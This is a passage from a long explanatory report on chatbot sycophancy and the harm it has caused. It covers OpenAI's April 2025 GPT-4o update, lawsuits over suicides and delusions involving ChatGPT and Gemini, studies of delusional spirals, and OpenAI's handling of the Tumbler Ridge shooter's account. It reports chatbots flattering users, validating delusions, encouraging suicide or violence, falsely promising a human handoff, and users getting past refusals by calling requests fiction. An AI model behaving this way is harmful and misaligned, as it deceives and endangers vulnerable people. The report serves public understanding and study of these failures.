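The role of memory is less certain. OpenAI wrote that a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect. Lambert notes that memory's effect is very hard to test, because a developer would have to invent users as varied as the real ones.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a similar test on 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to draw unwarranted agreement with a particular invented person. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message made unwarranted agreement 7 points more common on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. Someone else's profile made little difference, and the effect was weaker when a long technical conversation came between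 the profile and the message. Even without a profile, the models gave unwarranted agreement 34% of the time to people whose messages showed they did not want to hear disagreement, compared with 14% for those most receptive to it.

The experiment makes memory a plausible contributor to the April 2025 episode, but it does not measure what happened then, because it used invented people and explicit profiles that may be tidier than a real chatbot's memory. It also raises a doubt about OpenAI's first report, which listed more personalisation among the company's responses to the episode. Choosing a chatbot's tone differs from giving it a profile of the user, but a developer that offers both would need to test them together.

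### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these versions with small groups of users. One version, called HH, was the clear winner. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The automated tests, including those of behaviour, also looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot and its mirroring of them, but had not yet made that research part of the release process. It reserved red-teaming for its most advanced models and risky new products, and it expected this update to be "fairly subtle".

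The remaining test was the vibe check, in which some expert testers said HH felt slightly off. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said it tried too hard to prolong conversations and approved extravagantly of whatever users told it.

OpenAI and its employees differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote in its May report that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. The employees were mostly describing events from memory and some feared for their jobs, while OpenAI had an interest in making the warning sound vague. Outsiders cannot settle the point without the Slack messages. Both sides agree that the testers had doubts and that OpenAI launched the update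 anyway because users in the trial liked it, a decision the company has described as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a particularly poor tie-breaker because it was not independent of the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked and then tested whether users liked it, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well in both. Choosing the most popular of several versions also adds to the pressure toward flattery, much as choosing the highest-scoring of several replies did in Shapira and colleagues' experiment.

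Some people suspected that OpenAI had wanted this result, because flattery brings users back. Lambert rejects this and calls the episode a "simple training (and evaluation, so, tooling) error". He writes that those who train models' behaviour at the leading companies are not thinking about keeping users engaged. This may be true of them, but by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the product team, and such a measure can favour flattery even if no one intends it to. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, defended the measure by saying that people come back to a chatbot they find useful.

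### Whether OpenAI should have had a test

In its defence, OpenAI said that testing cannot anticipate everything. It wrote that it tests extensively for the severe risks it knows about, but that real use helps it find subtler problems such as changes in tone. It also said that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work.

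Some outsiders sympathize with the company over the decision it faced. Lambert estimates that a developer checks hundreds of measurements before a release, and says models often feel odd in ways nobody can pin down. The statistics blog post *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025) questions whether experts' impressions of a model's personality are stable, or indicate much about how risky an update is. A developer that stopped launches over vague feelings might stop many harmless ones.

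This defends the decision to overrule the testers better than it defends the missing test. Sycophancy was already a known problem, and it didn't take hundreds of millions of users to reveal it. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, included the instruction "don't be sycophantic", and OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and Georgetown Law points out that this test and the one by Sharma and colleagues were both freely available. Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy".

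OpenAI also had more recent warnings. In March 2025 Altman and other executives received many emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. That month OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study that included a month-long trial with 981 people. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, so this does not show that it harmed them, but it was a reason to be cautious about treating frequent use as a sign of success. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI did not take up the idea for months.

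It is less clear that a test would have stopped the update, and Adler himself asks what one would have shown. Sharma and colleagues' experiment with poems and arguments tests for something close to the flattery users complained about, and OpenAI could have run it cheaply. Their factual questions might have missed a model that got its facts right but encouraged an impulsive decision. If OpenAI had compared HH only with GG, which was already sycophantic, the difference might have looked small. Even a poor result might not have blocked the launch under the rules at the time.

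OpenAI promised to change those rules. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. It would sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and it would announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Sanmi Koyejo, a researcher at Stanford University, told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would take more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Three months after the rollback, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

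## 2025: long conversations that ended in delusion or suicide

OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update within days, but GPT-4o had gone along with its users before the update and continued to do so after the withdrawal. In August OpenAI acknowledged that the model had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency", though it called this rare. Families usually discovered these conversations too late, when they searched a relative's phone or computer.

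### Adam Raine, April 2025

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in Orange County, California, first used ChatGPT for help with homework. In December 2024, according to his parents' lawsuit, he told it that he was thinking of suicide and began asking about methods. Fortune (2025) reported from the complaint that ChatGPT answered him, sometimes including details of a crisis service but often not. After he attempted suicide in March, it allegedly helped him hide the signs, and he died in April.

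Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025. In announcing the suit, the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) said ChatGPT had "validated, encouraged and assisted" their son in planning his suicide. The parents allege that ChatGPT cut him off from his family by presenting itself as the only confidant who understood him. They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*).

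According to the complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages as self-harm content. ChatGPT's count is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reply that urges someone to call a suicide line also mentions suicide. The flagged messages are more troubling for OpenAI because, if its systems flagged them at the time, the conversations continued after the software had detected the danger.

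OpenAI responded in court that November. Its lawyers said the full chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused the death, Claims Journal (2025) reported. They said it had directed Adam to crisis services and people he trusted more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. He had also told it that he had asked people around him for help and been ignored, though the log cannot show whether this was true.

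According to The Decoder, OpenAI's lawyers added that the boy had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to act.

The two sides draw conflicting conclusions, but their numbers may be compatible. If ChatGPT referred Adam to help a little over 100 times and he raised suicide 213 times, at most about half of his mentions led to a referral. That would fit the family's complaint that help was often missing. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the family had quoted the chats selectively, and said it had given the transcripts to the court under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

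On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. The company's example was that ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period might give an answer that its safeguards are supposed to prevent. OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 not to provide self-harm instructions. It wrote that it had learned of the weakness "over time" but did not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether it knew before Adam died.

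### Zane Shamblin, July 2025

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who had just completed a master's degree at Texas A&M University, died by suicide in July 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in November. CNN reporters read nearly 70 pages of his chats from the hours before his death, and excerpts from thousands of pages written in the months before.

That last conversation lasted more than four hours. Shamblin said plainly that he intended to die, and ChatGPT mostly answered in his own slang, with affection and approval. It first gave him a crisis line number after about four and a half hours, according to CNN, and its final message told him he had done well.

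At one point ChatGPT told him that it was letting a human take over. When he asked whether it could really do that, it replied that it could not and that the message appeared automatically. Such a promise may be worse than none, because it can persuade someone that help is coming. The human review that OpenAI described a month later was for users who planned to harm other people.

His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to ignore his family as his depression deepened, and then to end his life. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the lawsuit. It also said it had updated ChatGPT's default model in October to recognise distress better and guide people towards real-world support.

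The log is good evidence of how ChatGPT responded and how late it gave the hotline number, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened if it had responded differently, because he had apparently made up his mind before the conversation started. Families suing OpenAI over deaths were still pursuing their claims in a San Francisco courtroom in late 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*.

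### Jonathan Gavalas, October 2025

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, who helped run his father's debt-relief company, used Google's Gemini. His father, Joel, said Jonathan had no known mental health problems but was estranged from his wife. Time reported that she had accused him of violence after asking for a divorce, and that he was facing a criminal case in which he had pleaded not guilty.

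The Wall Street Journal reviewed the transcripts for *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* (Jargon, 2026). Joel found the transcripts, equivalent to 2,000 printed pages, on his son's computer. Gavalas had started using Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, writing and travel plans. He then tried its voice mode, which can respond to emotion in a user's voice, and told it, "You're way too real." He talked to it about his marriage, and later about whether AI could be sentient.

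At one point he asked whether this was a role-playing game so realistic that the player could not tell it was a game. According to the lawsuit, as Gizmodo reported it, Gemini told him that he was having a "dissociation response" and encouraged him to overcome it. In 2021, by contrast, Jaswant Singh Chail's Replika character said it was a robot when Chail asked.

Gavalas named the Gemini chatbot Xia, and it began calling him its husband. It told him it needed a robotic body for them to be together. According to the suit, it sent him to a storage facility near Miami International Airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot. He told the chatbot he had gone there armed, but no truck came. Gemini also suggested that federal agents were watching him and that he could not trust his father. *Google's AI chatbot convinced a man they were in love* (Angelo, 2026) reports that, according to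 the lawsuit, Gemini urged him to stage a "mass casualty" event.

On 1 October Gemini sent Gavalas back for a medical mannequin and gave him a door code, which did not work. Edelson, who also represents the Gavalas family, argues that the addresses made the story more believable because Gavalas found real buildings at them. Meta's Big sis Billie had also given Thongbue Wongbandue an address and a door code.

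When the missions failed, Gemini told Gavalas they could be together only if he became a digital being, and it started a countdown to his death. He repeatedly said he was afraid and worried about his family. According to Fortune (2026), Gemini drafted him a suicide note that described his death as an upload of his consciousness. He died on 2 October.

In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had repeatedly given him the number of a crisis line. The company added that its models generally do well in such conversations but "are not perfect". The lawsuit claims that "no self-harm detection was triggered" and that no human ever intervened.

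These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a model's training can lead it to include a hotline number in its reply even if no separate system has detected anything. The transcripts show that Gemini told Gavalas several times that it was a language model engaged in role play, and that it sometimes tried to end the conversation, but the story resumed each time. In their final conversation it directed him to a hotline a couple of times, but earlier that day it had told him there would be "no more detours". Outsiders cannot check the claim about detection because Google has the records.

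The suit alleges that Google designed Gemini "to never break character". The reminders are evidence against "never", but they did little good because Gemini returned to the character after each one. Although Gemini was a general assistant, it made the same promise of being together after death that the companion chatbots from Replika and Chai had made. In its statement, Google did not address whether it had tested the model for weeks of romantic role play before release, and instead pointed to good results for a later model, Gemini 3.

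### Why length matters

Each time a user sends a message, the software gives the model the conversation so far, or as much of it as fits, and the model predicts a suitable reply. At the start of a chat, the model has little to go on besides its training, the developer's instructions and a sentence or two from the user. After several hundred messages, it has a long transcript in which it has already played a confidant or a wife, so it is likely to continue in that role. Many of the earlier messages are its own, and once it has made a concession, its later replies tend to make similar ones.

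Safety training competes with all of this, and the transcript can override it. This helps explain how Gemini could correctly say that it was a language model and soon afterwards return to being Xia.

Memory can extend the effect to new chats. If ChatGPT has stored that a user is "chosen" or that only the chatbot understands him, a new conversation starts with that idea. A limit on session length, like the one Microsoft imposed on Bing in 2023, would then give less protection. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was still researching how to make its safeguards hold across several conversations, so that the model would respond properly if someone mentioned suicide in one chat and later started another.

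Long conversations would be riskier even if the model's safeguards never weakened. Suppose a model handles each dangerous message properly 99% of the time and its failures are independent. The chance that it handles 100 such messages without a failure is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A company that tested single messages would report a score of 99%, but most people who sent 100 would get at least one bad answer. Real failures cluster, so this is only an illustration. If safeguards also weaken during a long conversation, as OpenAI said, the risk is higher than this calculation suggests.

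Developers mostly tested short exchanges because these take less work to write, run and grade. A grader can judge one answer in seconds, but a conversation of 500 messages has no single correct transcript, and the user's side of it depends on what the chatbot says. Ten months after Adam Raine's death, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described simulations of extended mental health conversations as a new kind of test. That May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced changes to help ChatGPT detect risk that emerges gradually.

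### What a test of single questions found

A study published in Psychiatric Services on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines filed their lawsuit, shows both the value and the limits of testing chatbots with single questions. Its lead author, Ryan McBain, is a health economist who teaches at Harvard Medical School (Harvard Gazette, 2025).

McBain and colleagues wrote 30 hypothetical questions about suicide, and psychiatrists and clinical psychologists rated each one from 1 to 5 for the risk that an answer might help someone to die. The researchers then put the questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and recorded whether the chatbot answered directly or deflected the question, for example by declining. They asked each chatbot every question 100 times according to HealthDay (2025), which would make 9,000 answers, but 1,000 times according to Psychiatric News (2025).

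The chatbots generally did well when the risk was very low or very high, but were inconsistent in between. 404 Media reported that ChatGPT gave direct answers to high-risk questions, the second-highest category, 78% of the time. The chatbots were also more hesitant about questions from people seeking therapeutic help. When ChatGPT referred users to a hotline, it consistently gave an outdated number, according to PsyPost.

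The 78% figure does not measure how dangerous the answers were, since a direct answer is not always harmful. But the design has strengths. Clinicians judged the risk before anyone saw the answers, and repeating each question showed how much the answers varied. Another team could also put the same questions to a newer model and compare the results.

Testing a chatbot with single questions cannot show how it behaves after months of conversation. A chatbot could decline all the most dangerous questions in this study and still behave as OpenAI described, giving a good answer on the first day and a bad one many messages later. A factual question that looks risky on its own may also be harmless when earlier messages show that a nurse or a novelist is asking.

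### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), based mainly at Stanford University, studied such conversations in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected the logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people with such experiences. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Of the conversations where the researchers could identify the model, most were with GPT-4o.

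Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. Some people manually carried a theme from one chat to the next. One user asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into new conversations and kept refining it. The chatbot wrote that this had built a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding".

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for labelling the messages, each describing something a user or chatbot might do. Some codes covered sycophancy, such as telling the user that an idea had grand significance. Others covered delusions, claims of sentience, expressions of love, mental health and talk of suicide or violence. There were too many messages to label by hand, so the researchers used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each code, the model read a message and the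 three before it, then scored how well the code fitted from 0 to 10. A score of 7 was usually enough for the code to apply, but the codes for harm and a few others required 9.

To check the model, people labelled 560 of the messages without seeing its answers. The model's answers matched the majority human label 77.9% of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 48.9% agreement, given how often the model and the people each gave yes labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.566, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The human raters agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.613 on a similar measure.

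The model's most common mistake was applying a code that people rejected, which accounted for 116 of the 124 disagreements. This is partly because the model had already flagged half of the messages in the sample, but the same mistake accounted for 30 of the 36 disagreements among randomly chosen messages. The study's percentages are therefore more likely to be too high than too low. Agreement also varied between codes. Kappa was only 0.08 for the chatbot's claims to abilities it lacked, so the results for that code are unreliable.

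According to the model's labels, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, 37.5% attached grand significance to the user or the conversation, and 21.2% presented the chatbot as sentient. Of the users' messages, 15.5% showed delusional thinking. About half of the logs involved a pseudoscientific theory, such as a method for travelling faster than light, and about half involved a belief that the chatbot was sentient.

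These beliefs often grew out of ordinary activities. One user had a chatbot play a recurring character from a screenplay and developed romantic feelings for it after it wrote love letters. Another doubted that the AI was sentient and showed it articles and the opinions of people they knew. Such scepticism can interrupt a delusion, but the chatbot dismissed it and persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering its secret.

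After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages, even when the researchers allowed for how far the conversation had progressed. Chatbots may keep people talking by declaring love, but someone who is already attached to a chatbot will also talk to it for longer and receive more declarations of love. The study cannot separate these explanations, and the researchers say that it shows only correlations.

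**Talk of suicide and violence.** Two of the researchers read every message that the model had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts and removed those marked wrongly, which left 69 messages about suicide or self-harm and 82 about violence towards others. The table shows how often the chatbots responded in each way. The categories overlap because one reply can acknowledge a feeling and also encourage an act.

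| What the user expressed | Chatbot acknowledged the feelings | Chatbot discouraged the act | Chatbot encouraged or facilitated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal or self-harm thoughts (69 messages) | 66.2% | 56.4% | 9.9% |
| Violent thoughts (82 messages) | 59.6% | 16.7% | 17% or 33.3% |

Discouragement included referring the user to outside help. The 9.9% is about seven of the 69 messages. With so few messages, the uncertainty would range from about 5% to 19% even if they were independent, and they were not, because the same people returned to the subject repeatedly. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

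The last percentage in the table has two values because the paper is inconsistent. Its main text gives 17%, while the figure caption gives 33.3%. The introduction also refers to a third of cases, and Moore and colleagues repeat 33.3% in their website summary. The caption gives 16.7% for discouraging violence, so the 17% in the main text may be that number used by mistake. One third seems likelier, but the published paper safely supports only a range from a sixth to a third. In one of these exchanges, a user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend threatened to kill people there. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to.

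None of these rates applies to chatbot users in general. The researchers recruited people who reported harm and left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Two of the 19 people accounted for nearly half of the messages. The study had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, and such users might well have received just as much flattery. The study is best read as a detailed description of conversations that went badly, which nobody outside the companies had previously been able to give on this scale.

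In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), Mehta, Moore and colleagues asked whether users had drawn the chatbots into their delusions or the chatbots had drawn in the users. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, and users did so in 15.3% of theirs. The researchers fitted a statistical model in which each side's delusional messages could make the other's more likely. When they removed the chatbot's influence on the user and refitted the model, it predicted the conversations significantly worse.

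This supports the idea of a loop, in which a delusional message from either side makes one from the other more likely. It also counts against the simplest defence of the chatbots, that they only echoed their users. But a better statistical fit does not prove causation. If the conversation turned to cosmology, for example, the topic itself might lead both sides to make wilder claims.

### A mathematical model of the spiral

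In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested whether only a careless or unwell person could fall into such a loop. Their imaginary user is "Bayesian", meaning that she reasons perfectly from what she is told, revising her beliefs by exactly the amount that probability theory prescribes for each new piece of evidence.

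At first she thinks the two possible answers to a question, such as whether vaccines are safe, are equally likely. The conversation then goes through rounds of four steps.

1. She states an opinion, chosen at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% convinced of something, she says it 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer and a 40% chance of pointing to the false one.
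3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π, it gives the sycophantic reply, which is whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. She updates her belief. She assumes that the chatbot is always impartial, so each fact multiplies the odds of the answer it favours by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

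Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if she becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds. Being 99% sure means odds of 99 to 1, so if she starts from even odds, she needs to hear 12 more facts for the false answer than against it (1.5^12 is about 130). With an impartial chatbot, the chance of her ever reaching that point is (0.4/0.6)^12, or about 0.8%.

When she voices the false opinion, sycophancy changes how likely the chatbot's next fact is to support it. The table shows these probabilities, calculated from the same settings. With an impartial chatbot, the probability is 40%.

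| Type of chatbot | Half of its replies are sycophantic | All of its replies are sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| It may invent facts | 70% | 100% |
| It reports only true facts | 52% | 64% |

Above 50%, the evidence she hears tends to push her further from the truth, which makes her more likely to voice the false opinion again next round. The chatbot does not aim to deceive her and strengthens the true opinion just as readily if she voices it. Some simulated users quickly become sure of the truth and others of the falsehood. When every reply was sycophantic and the chatbot could invent facts, about half of the users ended up deluded.

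The researchers ran 10,000 simulated conversations at each of 11 rates of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. A chatbot that invented facts at random also misled some users, but fewer than one that invented what they wanted to hear.

The chatbot's rate of sycophancy in this model stays the same throughout the conversation, yet a catastrophic spiral takes at least 12 rounds. A tester who looked at single replies would see only a mild bias towards agreement. Weakening safeguards are therefore not the only reason a long conversation can go wrong.

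Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first, a chatbot that never says anything false, reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to report. In the table, each of the two facts has a 40% chance of favouring the false answer, so there is a 64% chance that at least one does, and a fully sycophantic chatbot will always report one that does.

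The second remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic, so that she estimates how sycophantic it is as she goes along. She did much better, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, spirals remained more common than with an impartial chatbot. Beyond 60% they became rarer, because such constant flattery is easy to detect. A chatbot that reported only true facts was more dangerous to her than one that invented them, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

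The model's assumptions often don't hold in real life. The user hears only from the chatbot, so no friend, doctor or newspaper can correct her. She treats every fact as new and independent evidence, though a real chatbot often repeats a point in different words. She also starts undecided, though few people would start out thinking it as likely as not that they had discovered faster-than-light travel. By the same arithmetic, someone who began 99% sure of the truth would need to hear 23 more facts for the false answer than against it. Chandra and colleagues report that a stronger initial belief in the truth makes spirals rarer but leaves the pattern unchanged.

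The model also leaves out loneliness, lost sleep, romantic attachment and psychosis, all of which may matter more in a real case than how a person updates their beliefs. It shows that sycophancy is enough to cause a spiral under these assumptions, but other kinds of evidence are needed to establish how often this happens among real people.

The finding about warnings matches two well-known cases. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. Allan Brooks became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Their transcripts show that both men eventually suspected ChatGPT of flattering them but kept spiralling into delusion. Each was asking the same chatbot that had misled him, and had no simple way to tell which of its answers to believe.

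## 2025 and 2026: violent attacks and the decision to warn the police

Most people in delusional conversations with chatbots harmed only themselves, but some attacked others. A chatbot can contribute to violence by confirming a user's false belief that someone is an enemy, or by answering practical questions before an attack. In other cases, a company saw alarming messages and had to decide whether to call the police.

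### Stein-Erik Soelberg, August 2025

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former marketing executive, lived with his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Eberson Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had moved in with her in 2018, the year of his divorce. Police reports from late that year onwards describe problems with alcohol, suicide threats and suicide attempts. In August 2025 he killed her and then himself.

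Soelberg had posted many of his conversations with ChatGPT on YouTube and Instagram. He called the chatbot Bobby, considered it his best friend and expected to meet it again in the afterlife. He believed his mother was spying on him and trying to poison him. When he wrote that she had put psychedelic drugs in his car's air vents, ChatGPT accepted the story. It told him that symbols on a Chinese restaurant receipt related to his mother and a demon, and it encouraged him to test whether she was a spy. It assured him he was not insane and put his risk of delusion at "near zero".

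Soelberg's delusion, unlike Allan Brooks's mathematical one, was about the woman he lived with. Each chatbot reply that confirmed it made her seem more dangerous to him, and a man who believes someone is poisoning him may see violence as self-defence.

Soelberg chose which conversations to publish, and no one can tell from them what he would have done without ChatGPT. His troubles began years before ChatGPT existed, but he might not have come to suspect his mother without it. The executor of her estate sued OpenAI in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of his delusional thinking.

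Monitoring for threats might not have helped, because the best-known messages describe Soelberg's fear of his mother without mentioning any plan to harm her. The more direct remedy would have been for the chatbot to stop agreeing with him.

### Florida State University, April 2025

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people, Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba, and wounded six others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there. The local broadcaster WCTV was the first to make his ChatGPT logs public, a year later, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* (2026). The Chabba family's lawyer obtained a copy from the police, WFTV reported, so neither side chose which logs to include.

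Many of Ikner's questions would have been unremarkable in a history class. ClickOrlando (2026) reported that he asked how the American Revolution differed from modern terrorism, and asked several times about Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a government building in Oklahoma City in 1995. In March 2025 he asked whether the Columbine and Virginia Tech gunmen were considered terrorists. In April he asked how the country would react to a shooting at Florida State. According to WYSU (2026), Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that Ikner had also asked what gun and ammunition to use and when more people would be on campus. Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, and the state later sued the company.

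Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI in May 2026. She argued that the company should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate, PBS reported. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given only publicly available information, according to The Decoder. The company asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

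The point about public information is fair as far as causation goes, since a search engine could have answered most of these questions. It is less convincing on whether there was any warning. No single question revealed a plan, but the questions moved from past attacks to one at the user's own university, and then to weapons and crowds. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that some risks become clear only from a pattern across one long conversation or several. Even so, a criminology student might ask much the same things. The most revealing questions also came late, so a system that detected the pattern would have had little time to get a person to read the conversation and call the police.

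Other companies' chatbots have also answered such questions. In Wales in October 2025, 18-year-old Tristan Roberts murdered his mother after asking DeepSeek's chatbot about weapons. The chatbot refused at first, but answered when he said he was writing a book about serial killers.

### Tumbler Ridge, February 2026

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported that OpenAI had considered alerting the police about her months before the attack.

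She had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's monitoring process, and the table shows what happened to her account at each stage. The post was published in April 2026, so some details of the process may have been different when staff handled her case.

| Stage | How it works | Van Rootselaar's first account |
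|---|---|---|
| Automatic flag | Software, including classifiers and other language models, scans conversations for signs of danger | The software flagged it in June 2025 |
| Human review | Trained staff read the flagged messages in context and decide whether to dismiss, ban or escalate | Reviewers found that she had broken the rules |
| Ban | The company closes the account and tries to stop the user from opening another | OpenAI closed it, but she opened a second |
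| Risk assessment | Investigators use set criteria to judge whether harm to others is credible and imminent | Staff debated calling the police, and leaders judged that the case fell short |
| Referral | The company tells the police | None until after the shooting |

OpenAI applied different tests for closing an account and for calling the police, and Van Rootselaar's messages met only the first. When the company bans a user it considers dangerous without telling the police, it can no longer monitor that user, and nobody else knows to watch them. OpenAI discovered Van Rootselaar's second account only after the police had released her name.

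About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The Standard reported that some thought her messages pointed to real violence. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's reason in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She wrote that, from what OpenAI could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

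Victims and their families allege in lawsuits that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the department responsible for public relations, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiffs believe it but do not know it at first hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved and denied that public relations had played any part. Nobody disputes that the company considered a referral and decided against it.

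The two sides also disagree about how ChatGPT behaved. The magazine Mother Jones reported, partly from unnamed sources, that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to present violent scenarios as fiction to get around its safeguards, and had praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed. OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It said ChatGPT had refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

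OpenAI can reasonably cite those figures to defend the model's training, but they do little to justify the decision not to call the police. Each refusal of a violent request was also a warning sign, so more refusals gave OpenAI more reason to look closely at her.

EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports two further claims. OpenAI says that more than 10,000 messages contained no reference to the school or any plaintiff. According to one complaint, ChatGPT sent its last message to her on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing". Despite the apparent conflict, the claims could both be true, since that title does not name a school. If the complaint is right, the second account contained a much plainer warning than any OpenAI has described in the first, but that warning may have appeared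 only hours before the shooting.

Outsiders have had difficulty checking any of this. OpenAI refused to share the chat history with British Columbia's government, which sued in September 2026 (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The company then asked a US court to keep the logs quoted in the lawsuits secret, citing privacy law and the police investigation. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley largely rejected the request. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that she allowed only narrow redactions, including for guidance on making weapons, and noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy.

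### What changed after Canada intervened

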